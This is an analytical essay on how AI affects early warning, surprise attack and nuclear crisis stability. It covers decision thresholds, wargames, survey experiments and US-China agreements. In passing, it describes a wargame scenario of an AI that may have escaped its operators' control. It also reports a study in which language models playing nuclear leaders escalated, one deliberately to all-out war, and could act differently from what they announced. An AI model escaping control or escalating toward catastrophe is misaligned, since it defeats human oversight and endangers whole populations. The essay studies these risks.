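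Both assumptions are reasonable for missiles, since crews can get some bombers into the air within minutes and everybody knows about the satellites. They are less reliable for AI. If a planted program can wreck a military network in five minutes, the network's owners may have no way to protect it that quickly. A government that finds such a program also has reasons to keep quiet, perhaps to study it or to protect the source who revealed it. If it does, the attacker still expects surprise and is not deterred by the discovery.

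Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to deliberate and reduce the pressure to strike in haste on a false report. A trusted sensor can also reassure leaders by detecting nothing. In November 1979, American officers could dismiss their computers' report of a full-scale Soviet attack because satellites and radars showed no missiles.

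### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic version of the opposing argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, or that the other suspects this of them, so one may shoot in what feels like self-defence. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

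Warning can lead a fearful state to attack if it arrives before the rival is committed, if striking first would save more than hiding would, and if the rival can see or guess what the warned state is considering. A missile's plume appears only after the attacker has committed itself, so a state that detects it can retaliate but cannot prevent the attack by striking first. A state that learns a rival has sent drones to follow its submarines gets its warning while the rival could still call off an attack. The extra time makes this kind of warning more valuable, but it also makes preemption possible.

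The Six-Day War of 1967 shows how a false warning can contribute to an attack. In May the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt's chief of staff flew to Syria and found no build-up, but President Nasser kept sending divisions into Sinai. Israel called up its reserves, and on 5 June it destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Historians still disagree about what Nasser intended, and the war had other causes, including Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. But the false Soviet report helped prompt Egypt's deployment in Sinai, which looked to Israel like preparation for an attack.

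### How likely an attack must be before acting pays

A simple rule connects the two arguments. Let p be the probability that an attack is real, C the cost of acting on a false alarm, and L the extra loss from waiting when the attack is real. On average, waiting costs p × L and acting costs (1 − p) × C. Acting therefore pays when

p > C ÷ (C + L).

If L is 9 times C, a government should act once it puts the probability of an attack above 10 per cent. If L is 999 times C, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. It would then make sense to act on an alarm that is 99 per cent likely to be false, because a 1 per cent chance of attack is ten times the threshold. When attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector can produce alarms that are this likely to be false.

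L depends on what leaders believe about the attack. If they expect to recover and respond later, L is modest. If they think the attack would be decisive, L is close to everything they have, and the threshold drops towards zero. A government that wrongly thinks its rival's AI can disarm it will act on the same weak alarm as a government that is right.

C and L also depend on what the government does in response. The numbers in the table are invented, and only the ratio between them matters.

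| Response | C | L | Act if the probability of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call in extra staff to watch the networks | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Disconnect a military network | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Bomb the suspected source of the attack | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Launch nuclear missiles, believing that the submarines are safe | 9,900 | 100 | 99% |
| Launch nuclear missiles, believing that the submarines are lost | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

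The last two rows describe the same launch on the same evidence. A president who trusts the submarines to survive has little to lose by waiting, as Wright argued about false missile warnings. A president who thinks an enemy has found them might launch at a 50 per cent chance of attack, which is roughly the chance Petrov later said he had given the 1983 warning of being real. The table also shows why a government should need much less certainty to take a protective step that does little harm if the warning is false than to attack. At a 5 per cent chance of attack, it should call in staff and take none of the other steps listed.

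### What the rule leaves out

The formula assumes that acting works. If a preemptive strike had only a 1 in 100 chance of preventing the loss, the benefit of acting would fall from 999 times C to about 10 times C, and the threshold would rise from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent. Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power therefore apply to a frightened defender as well as an aggressor.

It also includes only two choices, when the best one is often to wait a few minutes and look again. Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite's report is a disadvantage only if the harm becomes irreversible in the meantime. The value of a second look depends on usable warning time, so faster attacks are dangerous even when they do no more damage than slow ones.

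The probability of attack is not fixed either, because it depends partly on what the other side fears. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, and a government sees a 6 per cent chance that its rival has decided to attack. It should wait. But suppose it also sees a 5 per cent chance that a rival with no such plan will attack out of fear. The combined probability is

0.06 + 0.94 × 0.05 = 0.107, or about 11 per cent,

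and the rule now favours acting. If the government puts its forces on alert, the rival has more to fear and the 5 per cent rises. This is Schelling's problem in numbers: two states that would each have waited can push each other over the threshold.

Low thresholds also require more precise probability estimates than anyone can make. An intelligence agency can perhaps tell a 5 per cent danger from a 50 per cent one, but not a 1 in 500 danger from a 1 in 2,000 one, and those fall on opposite sides of a 0.1 per cent threshold. When the threshold is that low, a decision to act based on the formula depends mostly on a guess about how terrible the attack would be.

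A detector that raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet weeks will also raise one about every two years. A state can survive decades of needlessly disconnecting a network that often, but if its response is a nuclear strike, the first false alarm starts a war. C includes only what the decision-maker cares about, so a leader who gives no weight to foreign deaths, or to the law against attacking a country that has done nothing, will set a lower threshold than one who does.

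### Acting before the launch

Some military planners want to stop missiles before they leave the ground. They call such operations "left of launch" because they come before the launch on a left-to-right timeline. The methods include hacking the command system, jamming its communications, sabotaging parts and bombing the launcher. In 2017 The New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic strikes on North Korea's missile programme in 2014, in the hope of making test launches fail. Many tests failed, but outside experts could not tell whether the cause was sabotage or poor manufacturing.

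Using sabotage to stop a real attack, rather than a test, requires someone to predict the attack before the missile has moved. AI makes such predictions more tempting by searching satellite images, intercepted messages and movements for unusual patterns. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study by Hersman, Younis and colleagues for the think tank CSIS, examined 28 surveillance and related technologies and classified the ways they could escalate a crisis.

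| Class of risk | What it means | How it could escalate a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | The technology helps a state anticipate a rival's action | The rival may feel it has to use its forces or lose them |
| Preemptive | The state can respond before the action is complete | Seeing mobile missiles leave their garrison invites an attack on them |
| Action-enabling | The state gains new military options | A drone that finds a launcher can also guide a strike to it |
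| Intrusive | The sensor has to enter the rival's territory or networks | The rival may take the spying for the start of an attack |
| Destructive | The tool can damage what it monitors | A program that reads orders may also alter or delete them |
| Clandestine | The advantage depends on secrecy | The rival may find it and suspect worse |
| Vulnerable | The rival can block or destroy it | If the rival shoots down a drone, the owner has to accept the loss or escalate |
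| Dual-use | It serves both nuclear and conventional missions | Watching ordinary submarines may look like hunting the nuclear-armed ones |

Prediction alone is the mildest of the first three, since a government might use it only to point more satellites at a launch pad or to make a phone call. The danger grows when the same system can also guide an attack. An underwater drone outside a naval base, for example, is intrusive and also provides the means to act before a submarine gets away. Satellites that detect missile plumes carry few of these risks, although they serve both nuclear and conventional purposes. They stay out of the rival's territory, report a launch that has already happened, and cannot damage anything.

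Protective moves can set off the same reaction. In one of Hersman and colleagues' examples, a state discovers that a rival is watching its nuclear weapons and moves them to safety, which gives the rival an incentive to strike before they get there. A purely defensive step may therefore not look defensive. The classification is based on the study team's judgement, so it does not show how often such events would happen.

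Left-of-launch operations have another problem, which is worse in a real crisis. Hacking a missile command system to prevent an attack causes the same failed links and missing messages as hacking it to prepare a disarming strike. The victim cannot easily tell which is happening and may decide to launch while it still can, even if it had not planned to attack.

### Cyber Surprise

RAND tested how people react to a threat of this kind in an exercise called Cyber Surprise. A newsletter article about RAND's report, *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, describes six sessions held in 2025. RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials played the president's cabinet-level security advisers.

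The crisis begins when American intelligence learns that China has built an AI system called LING MAO, which can write software, analyse it and repair its flaws. American spies start to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks as the flaws they relied on are patched. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and others disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests Beijing is responsible, but it could also be an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, or somebody else taking advantage of the confusion.

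Many players favoured aggressive countermeasures, such as sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting the United States' remaining access before it vanished, and some raised the possibility of stealing the system. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a permanent shift in the balance of power, which means a very large L in the threshold rule. L was also growing while they talked, because the United States was losing access and a weapon that depends on an unpatched flaw becomes less useful every day.

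The first sign of danger in the scenario was a rival repairing its own networks, a clearly defensive operation. The players had early warning of a capability but no reliable information on how good it was or how far comparable American systems had progressed. This seems worse than having either good intelligence or none, because a government that had never heard of LING MAO would have had no reason to sabotage it, and one that understood the system might have found it less frightening.

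That comparison is a conjecture, because the exercise did not test it. All six sessions used the same scenario, and its designers had chosen to include a disappearing advantage and uncertainty about who was responsible. Players who risk nothing may also be bolder than real officials. Cyber Surprise is part of RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, which is meant to identify the plans governments would need, not to estimate how likely they are to escalate.

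The earlier exercise by Predd and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Its scenario began with a $200 billion Chinese project to achieve AGI within 12 months. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage gave more aggressive advice. Those who worried more about threats to humanity than about falling behind were more open to an understanding with China. The players were not assigned these beliefs at random, so some may have been more hawkish to begin with. The result still fits the threshold rule, and it suggests that arguments about whether AI is decisive can affect policy before anyone has built a decisive system.

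In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) consider it dangerous in itself to expect an overwhelming first-mover advantage, because that expectation drives an all-out race. A game called Breakwater may provide more direct evidence on when rivals would sabotage each other's AI projects, but RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers only initial observations and hypotheses from it.

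### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Warning reports increasingly pass through AI, so how AI systems reason about a crisis also matters. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The three language models played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's action before choosing its own.

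Nuclear threats and nuclear use are separate results, although two of the figures happen to be the same.

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations | 95% of games |
| At least one side crossed the threshold for using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 95% of games |
| At least one side reached the level of threatening strategic nuclear strikes | 76% of games |
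| A model reached all-out strategic nuclear war | Three times |

The figure for tactical use may be slightly too high, because it includes every action above that threshold, and some of the more extreme options were only threats. Only one of the three all-out wars was deliberate. Gemini chose it by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but the game replaced it with all-out war, because it occasionally escalated nuclear-level actions to simulate accidents. GPT-5.2's opponent could see the resulting action but not that it was unintended.

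The models could identify Schelling's problem, but this did not reliably restrain them. In another game with the first-strike scenario, Claude noted that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and de-escalated. In a different scenario, it identified a dangerous spiral but still escalated sharply to avoid looking weak. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

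GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline than in open-ended ones. On an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000, its median peak in open-ended games was 175, within the range for nuclear signals. In games with a deadline it was 900, beyond a threat of strategic strikes. A closing window for action seems to have affected the model much as it affected the players in Cyber Surprise. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, and Payne acknowledges that he can't completely isolate the effect of time.

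There are stronger reasons not to read these results as a forecast. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further in a turn, and a side with enough territory won outright, so the game rewarded aggression. The models also read that one of the two leaders had a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. Payne ran only 21 games, did not vary the quality of warning, and used three models that newer ones have since replaced. The study is useful mainly as a caution about AI advisers. A model that seems restrained in ordinary tests may recommend something very different when told that time is running out, and a warning system would send it that message.

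### When the attack is visible

People seem to respond more calmly to an attack they can see, even if AI carries it out. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* drew on expert interviews, future scenarios and an off-the-record workshop in Washington with the office of NATO's chief scientist. Workshop participants considered a hypothetical attack in the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones and ranked possible responses by how escalatory they seemed.

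Participants preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. One option was to detonate a nuclear weapon for its electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics over a wide area. They considered this highly escalatory and politically unacceptable over NATO territory. The researchers concluded that the choice of target, physical damage and casualties drive escalation, and that AI involvement does not by itself make nuclear use more likely.

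This result seems to conflict with Cyber Surprise, but the situations were different. The drone attack was local, NATO could see and answer it, and nothing suggested that NATO would lose the ability to respond if it waited. LING MAO did no visible damage at first, yet players feared that its effects would be permanent. Both results make sense if governments respond to what they expect to lose and care little whether a machine or a person is responsible. However, the participants also differed, and one workshop on one imaginary attack is weak evidence.

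This evidence is even weaker as a guide to early warning, because the attack had already begun. A government that has only a prediction has to guess at the casualties, and it may guess too high. The Atlantic Council researchers warn that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for misperception, and that complex AI systems make it hard to tell foreign interference from a malfunction. Their main finding is therefore more reassuring about visible AI weapons than about suspected AI attacks.

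### Why uncertainty may make states careful

Horowitz questions the assumption, made in many predictions of disaster, that governments will rush unreliable AI into their nuclear forces. Armed forces want weapons that work, test them at length and dislike giving up control, especially over anything that could start a nuclear war. The less certain officers are about what an algorithm will do, the more reluctant they should be to let it decide, so on this view their uncertainty may protect against some of AI's dangers.

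Horowitz expects the risk to change as a technology matures. At first, people trust a new system more than it deserves. This is the most dangerous period, because an officer may accept a false warning that Petrov would have doubted. After some failures, people trust the system too little and may ignore a tool that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their trust comes to match the system's performance. Some excess distrust may be useful in missile warning, where accepting one false report could be catastrophic.

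A weakness of this argument is that caution about nuclear weapons does not always extend to the reports leaders read. The American analyst who asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo was using an ordinary office tool that no nuclear safety procedure covered. Horowitz's own account of overconfidence helps explain the mistake. He also concedes that the evidence is too limited to say who is right about AI and nuclear stability in general.

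Uncertainty could also restrain an attacker, because nobody can test a disarming strike without starting a war. But this restraint depends on the attacker believing it can safely wait. If it fears that its rival is about to strike, the same uncertainty may lead it to strike first.

Horowitz puts the most weight on how confident a state is that it could retaliate after a first strike. A confident state has little reason to take risks with untested AI. North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, which have more cause to worry about their forces, may find automation more tempting. The threshold rule gives the same result, because a secure deterrent makes L small, and a state with a small L can more safely disbelieve an alarm. The states most likely to buy fast and poorly tested warning systems would therefore also act on the weakest evidence from them.

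## What states can do when they cannot see

A government that cannot detect a rival's AI operations can still ask the rival to announce them. It can also organise its own forces so that a surprise attack would achieve little. Nuclear powers do both even though they have satellites.

### How states announce missile launches

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should land, and it stays valid for four days in case of delays. The two countries exchange the notices through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. In 2023 Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States but said it would keep sending the notices. India and Pakistan have a similar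 agreement, as do Russia and China.

A state that receives notice of a missile test does not have to trust it, because satellites and radar show whether the missile left from the announced site and where it is heading. A state that announced one test and then fired two hundred missiles would gain a moment's hesitation at most. The notice gives an innocent explanation in advance for a launch the sensors would detect anyway. It also has to reach the people watching the screens, which Norway's letter failed to do in 1995.

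### What an AI notice could cover

Launch notices are a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misreading another state. Another is the Vienna Document, under which European and North American states announce large army exercises at least 42 days ahead. The usual threshold is 9,000 troops. An AI agreement would also need a threshold, which would be fairly easy to set for drones because they can be counted, but hostile software has no obvious unit to count.

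| Subject of the notice | Could the other side check it? | What a cheat would gain |
|---|---|---|
| A large drone exercise | Mostly: satellites and radar can confirm the place, the date and rough numbers | Cover for massing drones before an attack |
| A patrol by autonomous underwater drones | Hardly at all, unless its own ships come across them | The rival may ignore drones that are following its submarines |
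| A cyber exercise | No, if it takes place on the state's own networks | An innocent explanation for preparations |
| An accident, such as a program that has spread too far | Partly, by comparing technical details with its own logs | An excuse for a deliberate attack |

Even for the drone exercise, the recipient could not confirm that the drones were autonomous, since a piloted drone can look exactly the same.

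Honest notices would make alarms more informative. In the earlier example, with one attack in 10,000 weeks, a single alarm from a 99 per cent accurate detector meant only about a 1 per cent chance of attack. Suppose that exercises cause nine tenths of the false alarms, and that the rival announces all of its exercises. Unexplained false alarms then fall from 1 per cent of quiet weeks to 0.1 per cent. For an alarm that matches no announcement, the chance of attack is

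(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09, or 9 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the attacker does not announce the attack as an exercise. If the attacker does, the victim will discount the alarm raised by the real attack, as Israel discounted Egypt's manoeuvres in 1973. Notices are therefore safest when the recipient keeps watching the announced event and checks it against the notice.

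War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) argues that a departure from such shared expectations could provide early warning. That is plausible for a state that has announced its exercises for years and suddenly stops. But the signal is ambiguous, because states also stop for political reasons. It can also come too late to warn of an attack. Russia ended its reporting under the Vienna Document in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

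### Hotlines

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. In 2013 the two governments extended the work of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to cyber crises. According to War on the Rocks, President Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

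A hotline lets a government ask what is happening, but the answer may be false. If a Chinese official called to say that a runaway program had attacked an American network, the Americans could not immediately tell whether this was true, and a government that lied could gain hours. An honest official might also be wrong, as OpenAI would have been if someone had asked it about Hugging Face a few days after the intrusion.

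OpenAI and Hugging Face established who was responsible by comparing details of stolen credentials. A state calling to say that its program had escaped could likewise back up its assurance by sending the program's code, the addresses it used and a way to stop it. The victim could test all of these on its own machines within minutes, and a state that was really attacking would be reluctant to supply a working off switch. But an honest state would have to hand a rival one of its cyber weapons, so it might delay the call until it was sure that the rival had noticed the program.

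The hotline also has to be open. Beijing suspended its military hotline with Washington in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan, and agreed to restore it in November 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two sides have made little use of it since. In February 2023, while the hotline was suspended, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. China has cut off military contact as a form of protest, which makes contact least available when relations are worst.

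### An Autonomous Incidents Agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a forum in which states would share information about their deployment of military systems that use machine learning, to stop accidents from escalating. It would be modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which told American and Soviet crews how to behave when they met but did not limit how many ships either side could have. The 1972 agreement forbade crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns at each other's ships, for example, and the two navies met every year to review complaints.

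That agreement worked largely because every incident had witnesses on both sides. A captain could photograph a ship that had come too close. A destroyer's crew could likewise photograph a drone boat that cut across their path, without needing to know whether a person or a program was steering. Rules about behaviour, such as a minimum distance from crewed ships, therefore avoid the need to verify autonomy. They would be much less useful for underwater drones and software, because there may be no one who sees what these do.

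A cheating state could harass or probe a rival and blame each incident on a malfunction. The rival might believe this excuse once, but regular meetings would make it harder to believe repeatedly, especially if the incidents kept happening near the rival's submarine bases.

The regular talks between the US and Chinese navies on encounters at sea and in the air are a suitable place to begin. The most recent round was held in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The public account of that meeting does not mention autonomous systems.

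### What the United States and China have agreed

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) called this a first for the two countries, but said it was unclear whether further talks would follow. The statement covers only the final decision, so software may still sort the sensor data, estimate the danger and rank the options for the person who decides.

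Neither side can check whether the other complies, because compliance and violation may differ by only one setting inside a command system. A state that secretly automated its retaliation would be more certain that it could strike back after losing its leaders, but it would risk launching by mistake.

Little further cooperation followed until 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI at several summits.

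| 2026 | What they agreed or announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Talks between the two governments on AI | The agenda |
| September, Washington | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents | When the channel opens, what counts as an incident and what each side must disclose |
| September, Washington | A memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication, "as soon as possible" | Whether it creates a new hotline, and which events require a call |
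| 19 November, Shenzhen | By the American account, no major military operation without a human involved | What "major" and "involved" mean, and how anyone would monitor compliance |
| 19 November, Shenzhen, with Russia | A dialogue on reducing nuclear risks | Any timetable |

The September entries come from the official list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) describes the gaps in the incident channel. 聯合新聞網's *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄 北京稱將「盡快」完成* reports that the White House left the military memorandum off its list of results. It also reports that the two militaries signed two memoranda in 2014, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on safe behaviour at sea and in the air. They could therefore add autonomous systems to existing arrangements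 instead of creating new ones.

The Shenzhen understanding is the most relevant to autonomous attacks and also the vaguest. It rests on what US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency gave a more general version, in which Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day, Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" but gave no details. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work in practice.

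How much a state would gain by cheating depends on the weapon. In the espionage campaign of 2025, a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude up to 4 hours, so removing that person would have saved hardly any time. But requiring a person to approve each strike could make a drone swarm useless under heavy jamming. If the understanding requires a person only to launch the operation, however, it would permit an autonomous swarm as long as an officer had ordered the attack.

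Different officials are also in charge of the incident channel and the military talks. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, with Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in charge, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent has said that it could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Such a channel might have helped if OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company. It is less clear that a naval commander who found an unknown drone behind a submarine could use it.

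The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes more specific proposals that two researchers from a long-running unofficial dialogue published before the September summit. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and wants a shared definition of human control and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has endorsed these ideas.

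A ban on attacking nuclear command systems would be easier to check than a promise about human control, because the victim may find evidence of an attack. The victim still might not know who was responsible or whether a human gave the order, so a complete ban on intruding into these systems would be easier to check than one that applied only to AI. A complete ban would also require more of both governments, because each would have to give up a way of spying on the other's nuclear forces.

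### When a state wants to be seen

A government that relies on fear has a reason to reveal that it has handed authority to a machine. A threat of nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer programmed to launch would do so regardless. Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel is likely to win, because the other driver then has to swerve to avoid a crash.

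*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had publicly warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. This warning did not mention nuclear weapons. In the next version of the story, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. Some participants read that Putin would make the decision, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically.

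| Study | Participants | Differences in design |
|---|---|---|
| 1, September 2023 | 800 members of the public | The text stated that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision |
| 2, February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | The text left out that statement, so the two threats were more alike |
| 3, October 2024 | 117 members of Parliament | The wording of study 2, but each participant read both threats, in random order |

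After the vague warning in the first study, 35 per cent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

Participants who read about the automated system also put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read that Putin would decide. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read that Putin would decide. Automation did not significantly increase participants' fear of Russia in general or their support for military spending, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat had already raised both.

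All three studies produced some evidence that automation makes a threat more credible or more effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call it "somewhat inconsistent". The public thought an automated system was more likely to launch by accident, but the members of Parliament did not. The large effect in the first study may also be partly due to its blunt statement that a computer would make the final decision.

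The more important limitation for early warning is that participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. In reality, nobody may be able to confirm this. A leader could announce an automated system, keep control of the weapons and hope to frighten opponents as much as a real system would. If opponents suspected a bluff, the leader might have to actually connect the system and find a way to prove it.

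The experiments concern a threat made in support of an invasion, not automated retaliation for a nuclear attack. The Soviet Union built something closer to automated retaliation, a system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected them and could not reach the leadership, it passed authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the system as fundamentally defensive. The Soviet Union kept it secret, which made it useless as a threat. But it may have reassured Soviet leaders that they could wait out a doubtful warning, because someone would retaliate even if they were dead.

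### Why states hide anyway

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump explaining after the September summit why the United States would not share more about its AI with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Kissinger made a similar comment in 2019, that the other side's ignorance is a weapon. A state that is behind also has a reason for secrecy, because openness would reveal its weakness. States can sometimes show a result while hiding how they achieve it. For example, the United States is known to have missile submarines, but their value depends on keeping their locations secret. This is much harder with a cyber weapon, because demonstrating it usually reveals what the victim needs to repair.

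Secrecy also makes traditional arms control harder. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that counting and capping weapons does not suit a general-purpose technology like AI. Inspectors can count missile silos, but an AI program can run on civilian computers, and its owner can copy it in minutes. According to War on the Rocks, deep uncertainty about AI's future military value also makes great powers reluctant to accept any limit on it.

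The objection is convincing against a cap on military AI itself. It is weaker against limits on the hardware an AI-enabled attack would need, such as interceptors in orbit or armed drones near a border, because states can still count that hardware. It does not apply to notices and hotlines, because they leave each side free to build what it likes. That freedom also limits what they can achieve, because a rival could honour every such agreement while preparing a disarming strike.

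### Making surprise matter less

The other approach requires no cooperation from the rival. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and then deciding how to respond, instead of launching on warning. Frelinger and Mueller apply a similar idea to the development of AGI. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy draws on what made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. It calls for making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces as those forces change. It aims to avoid disaster whichever way the technology develops and to keep future leaders' options open, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

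Hendrycks and colleagues' Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on each state being able to sabotage the other's AI projects, which is easiest if data centres are fragile. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout instead calls for American data centres that can withstand an attack. Rideout requires much less from intelligence agencies, because a saboteur has to recognise a dangerous project abroad and judge how close it is to success, while a government can test at home whether its networks recover from an attack. But resilience would also protect a reckless project from outsiders who wanted to stop it.

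For nuclear powers, the most important kind of resilience is a retaliatory force that survives even if nobody sees the attack coming. Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten with a probability of

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, or 35 per cent.

At least one submarine therefore survives 65 per cent of the time, even though the attacker is very good at finding them. With only two at sea, the figure falls to 19 per cent. However, the chances may not be independent, because a single breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine at once. Forces that an attacker must find in different ways, such as submarines and mobile launchers, are safer for the same reason that two different kinds of sensor are safer.

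The survivors also need orders. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Like Dead Hand, the letter is meant for the loss of the country's leaders and leaves the last step to an officer. But it does not depend on automatic sensors, and the captain can spend days checking whether Britain still exists before opening it.

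A third form of resilience is time. In *The Age of AI* (2021), Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher proposed that the major powers develop accepted methods of maximising decision time in a crisis, so that people could make irrevocable decisions at a pace that allows for thought. A state can gain usable warning time either by detecting and checking faster or by lengthening the period before the harm becomes irreversible.

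The second is often easier. In the earlier example of a planted program, the victim responded 12 minutes too late. If a separate backup network would take the attacker another two hours to disable, the usable warning time becomes

120 − 12 = 108 minutes.

This works only if the victim notices the first failure and the attacker has not already planted something in the backup.

States could also agree to slow down their forces, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles or keeping missile submarines far from each other's coasts. Both steps would give each side more time but would reward cheating. Nobody can check the position of a submarine that is built to stay hidden, and a state that secretly kept its warheads on its missiles would be ready hours before its rival. Even without cheating, a crisis could set off a race to put the warheads back. A backup network carries none of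 these risks, so measures a state can take alone are the better place to start.

| Failure of detection | Surviving nuclear forces | Backups and resilient networks | More decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the attack until it does harm | The victim can still retaliate | They limit the damage | No help before the first harm, but useful if worse is to come |
| A false alarm | Leaders can afford to wait | Leaders have less to fear from waiting | Officers can look for the error |
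| Nobody knows who attacked | Retaliation can wait, but it eventually needs a target | They work whoever the attacker is | Investigators can do more before leaders act |
| A rival secretly learns to find hidden forces | No help: these are the forces at risk | Little help | No help |
| A rival quickly seizes territory from a state without nuclear weapons | No help, unless an ally is willing to use its own | They help the victim go on fighting | Some help, if allies use the time to send forces |

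Resilience makes waiting less dangerous in the first three rows, but in the fourth it fails without anyone noticing. States therefore still need capability warning, even if they have surviving forces.

A state can fill part of that gap by testing its own systems for weaknesses. Since the Cold War, the US Navy has run a programme that looks for ways to detect its own missile submarines, so that it can fix weaknesses before a rival exploits them. AI makes the same method cheap for computer networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the AI Security Institute's hardest test network cost so little that a defence ministry could afford to run one on a copy of its own systems every night. The ministry would not learn what a rival intends, and it would underestimate the danger if the rival had better models.
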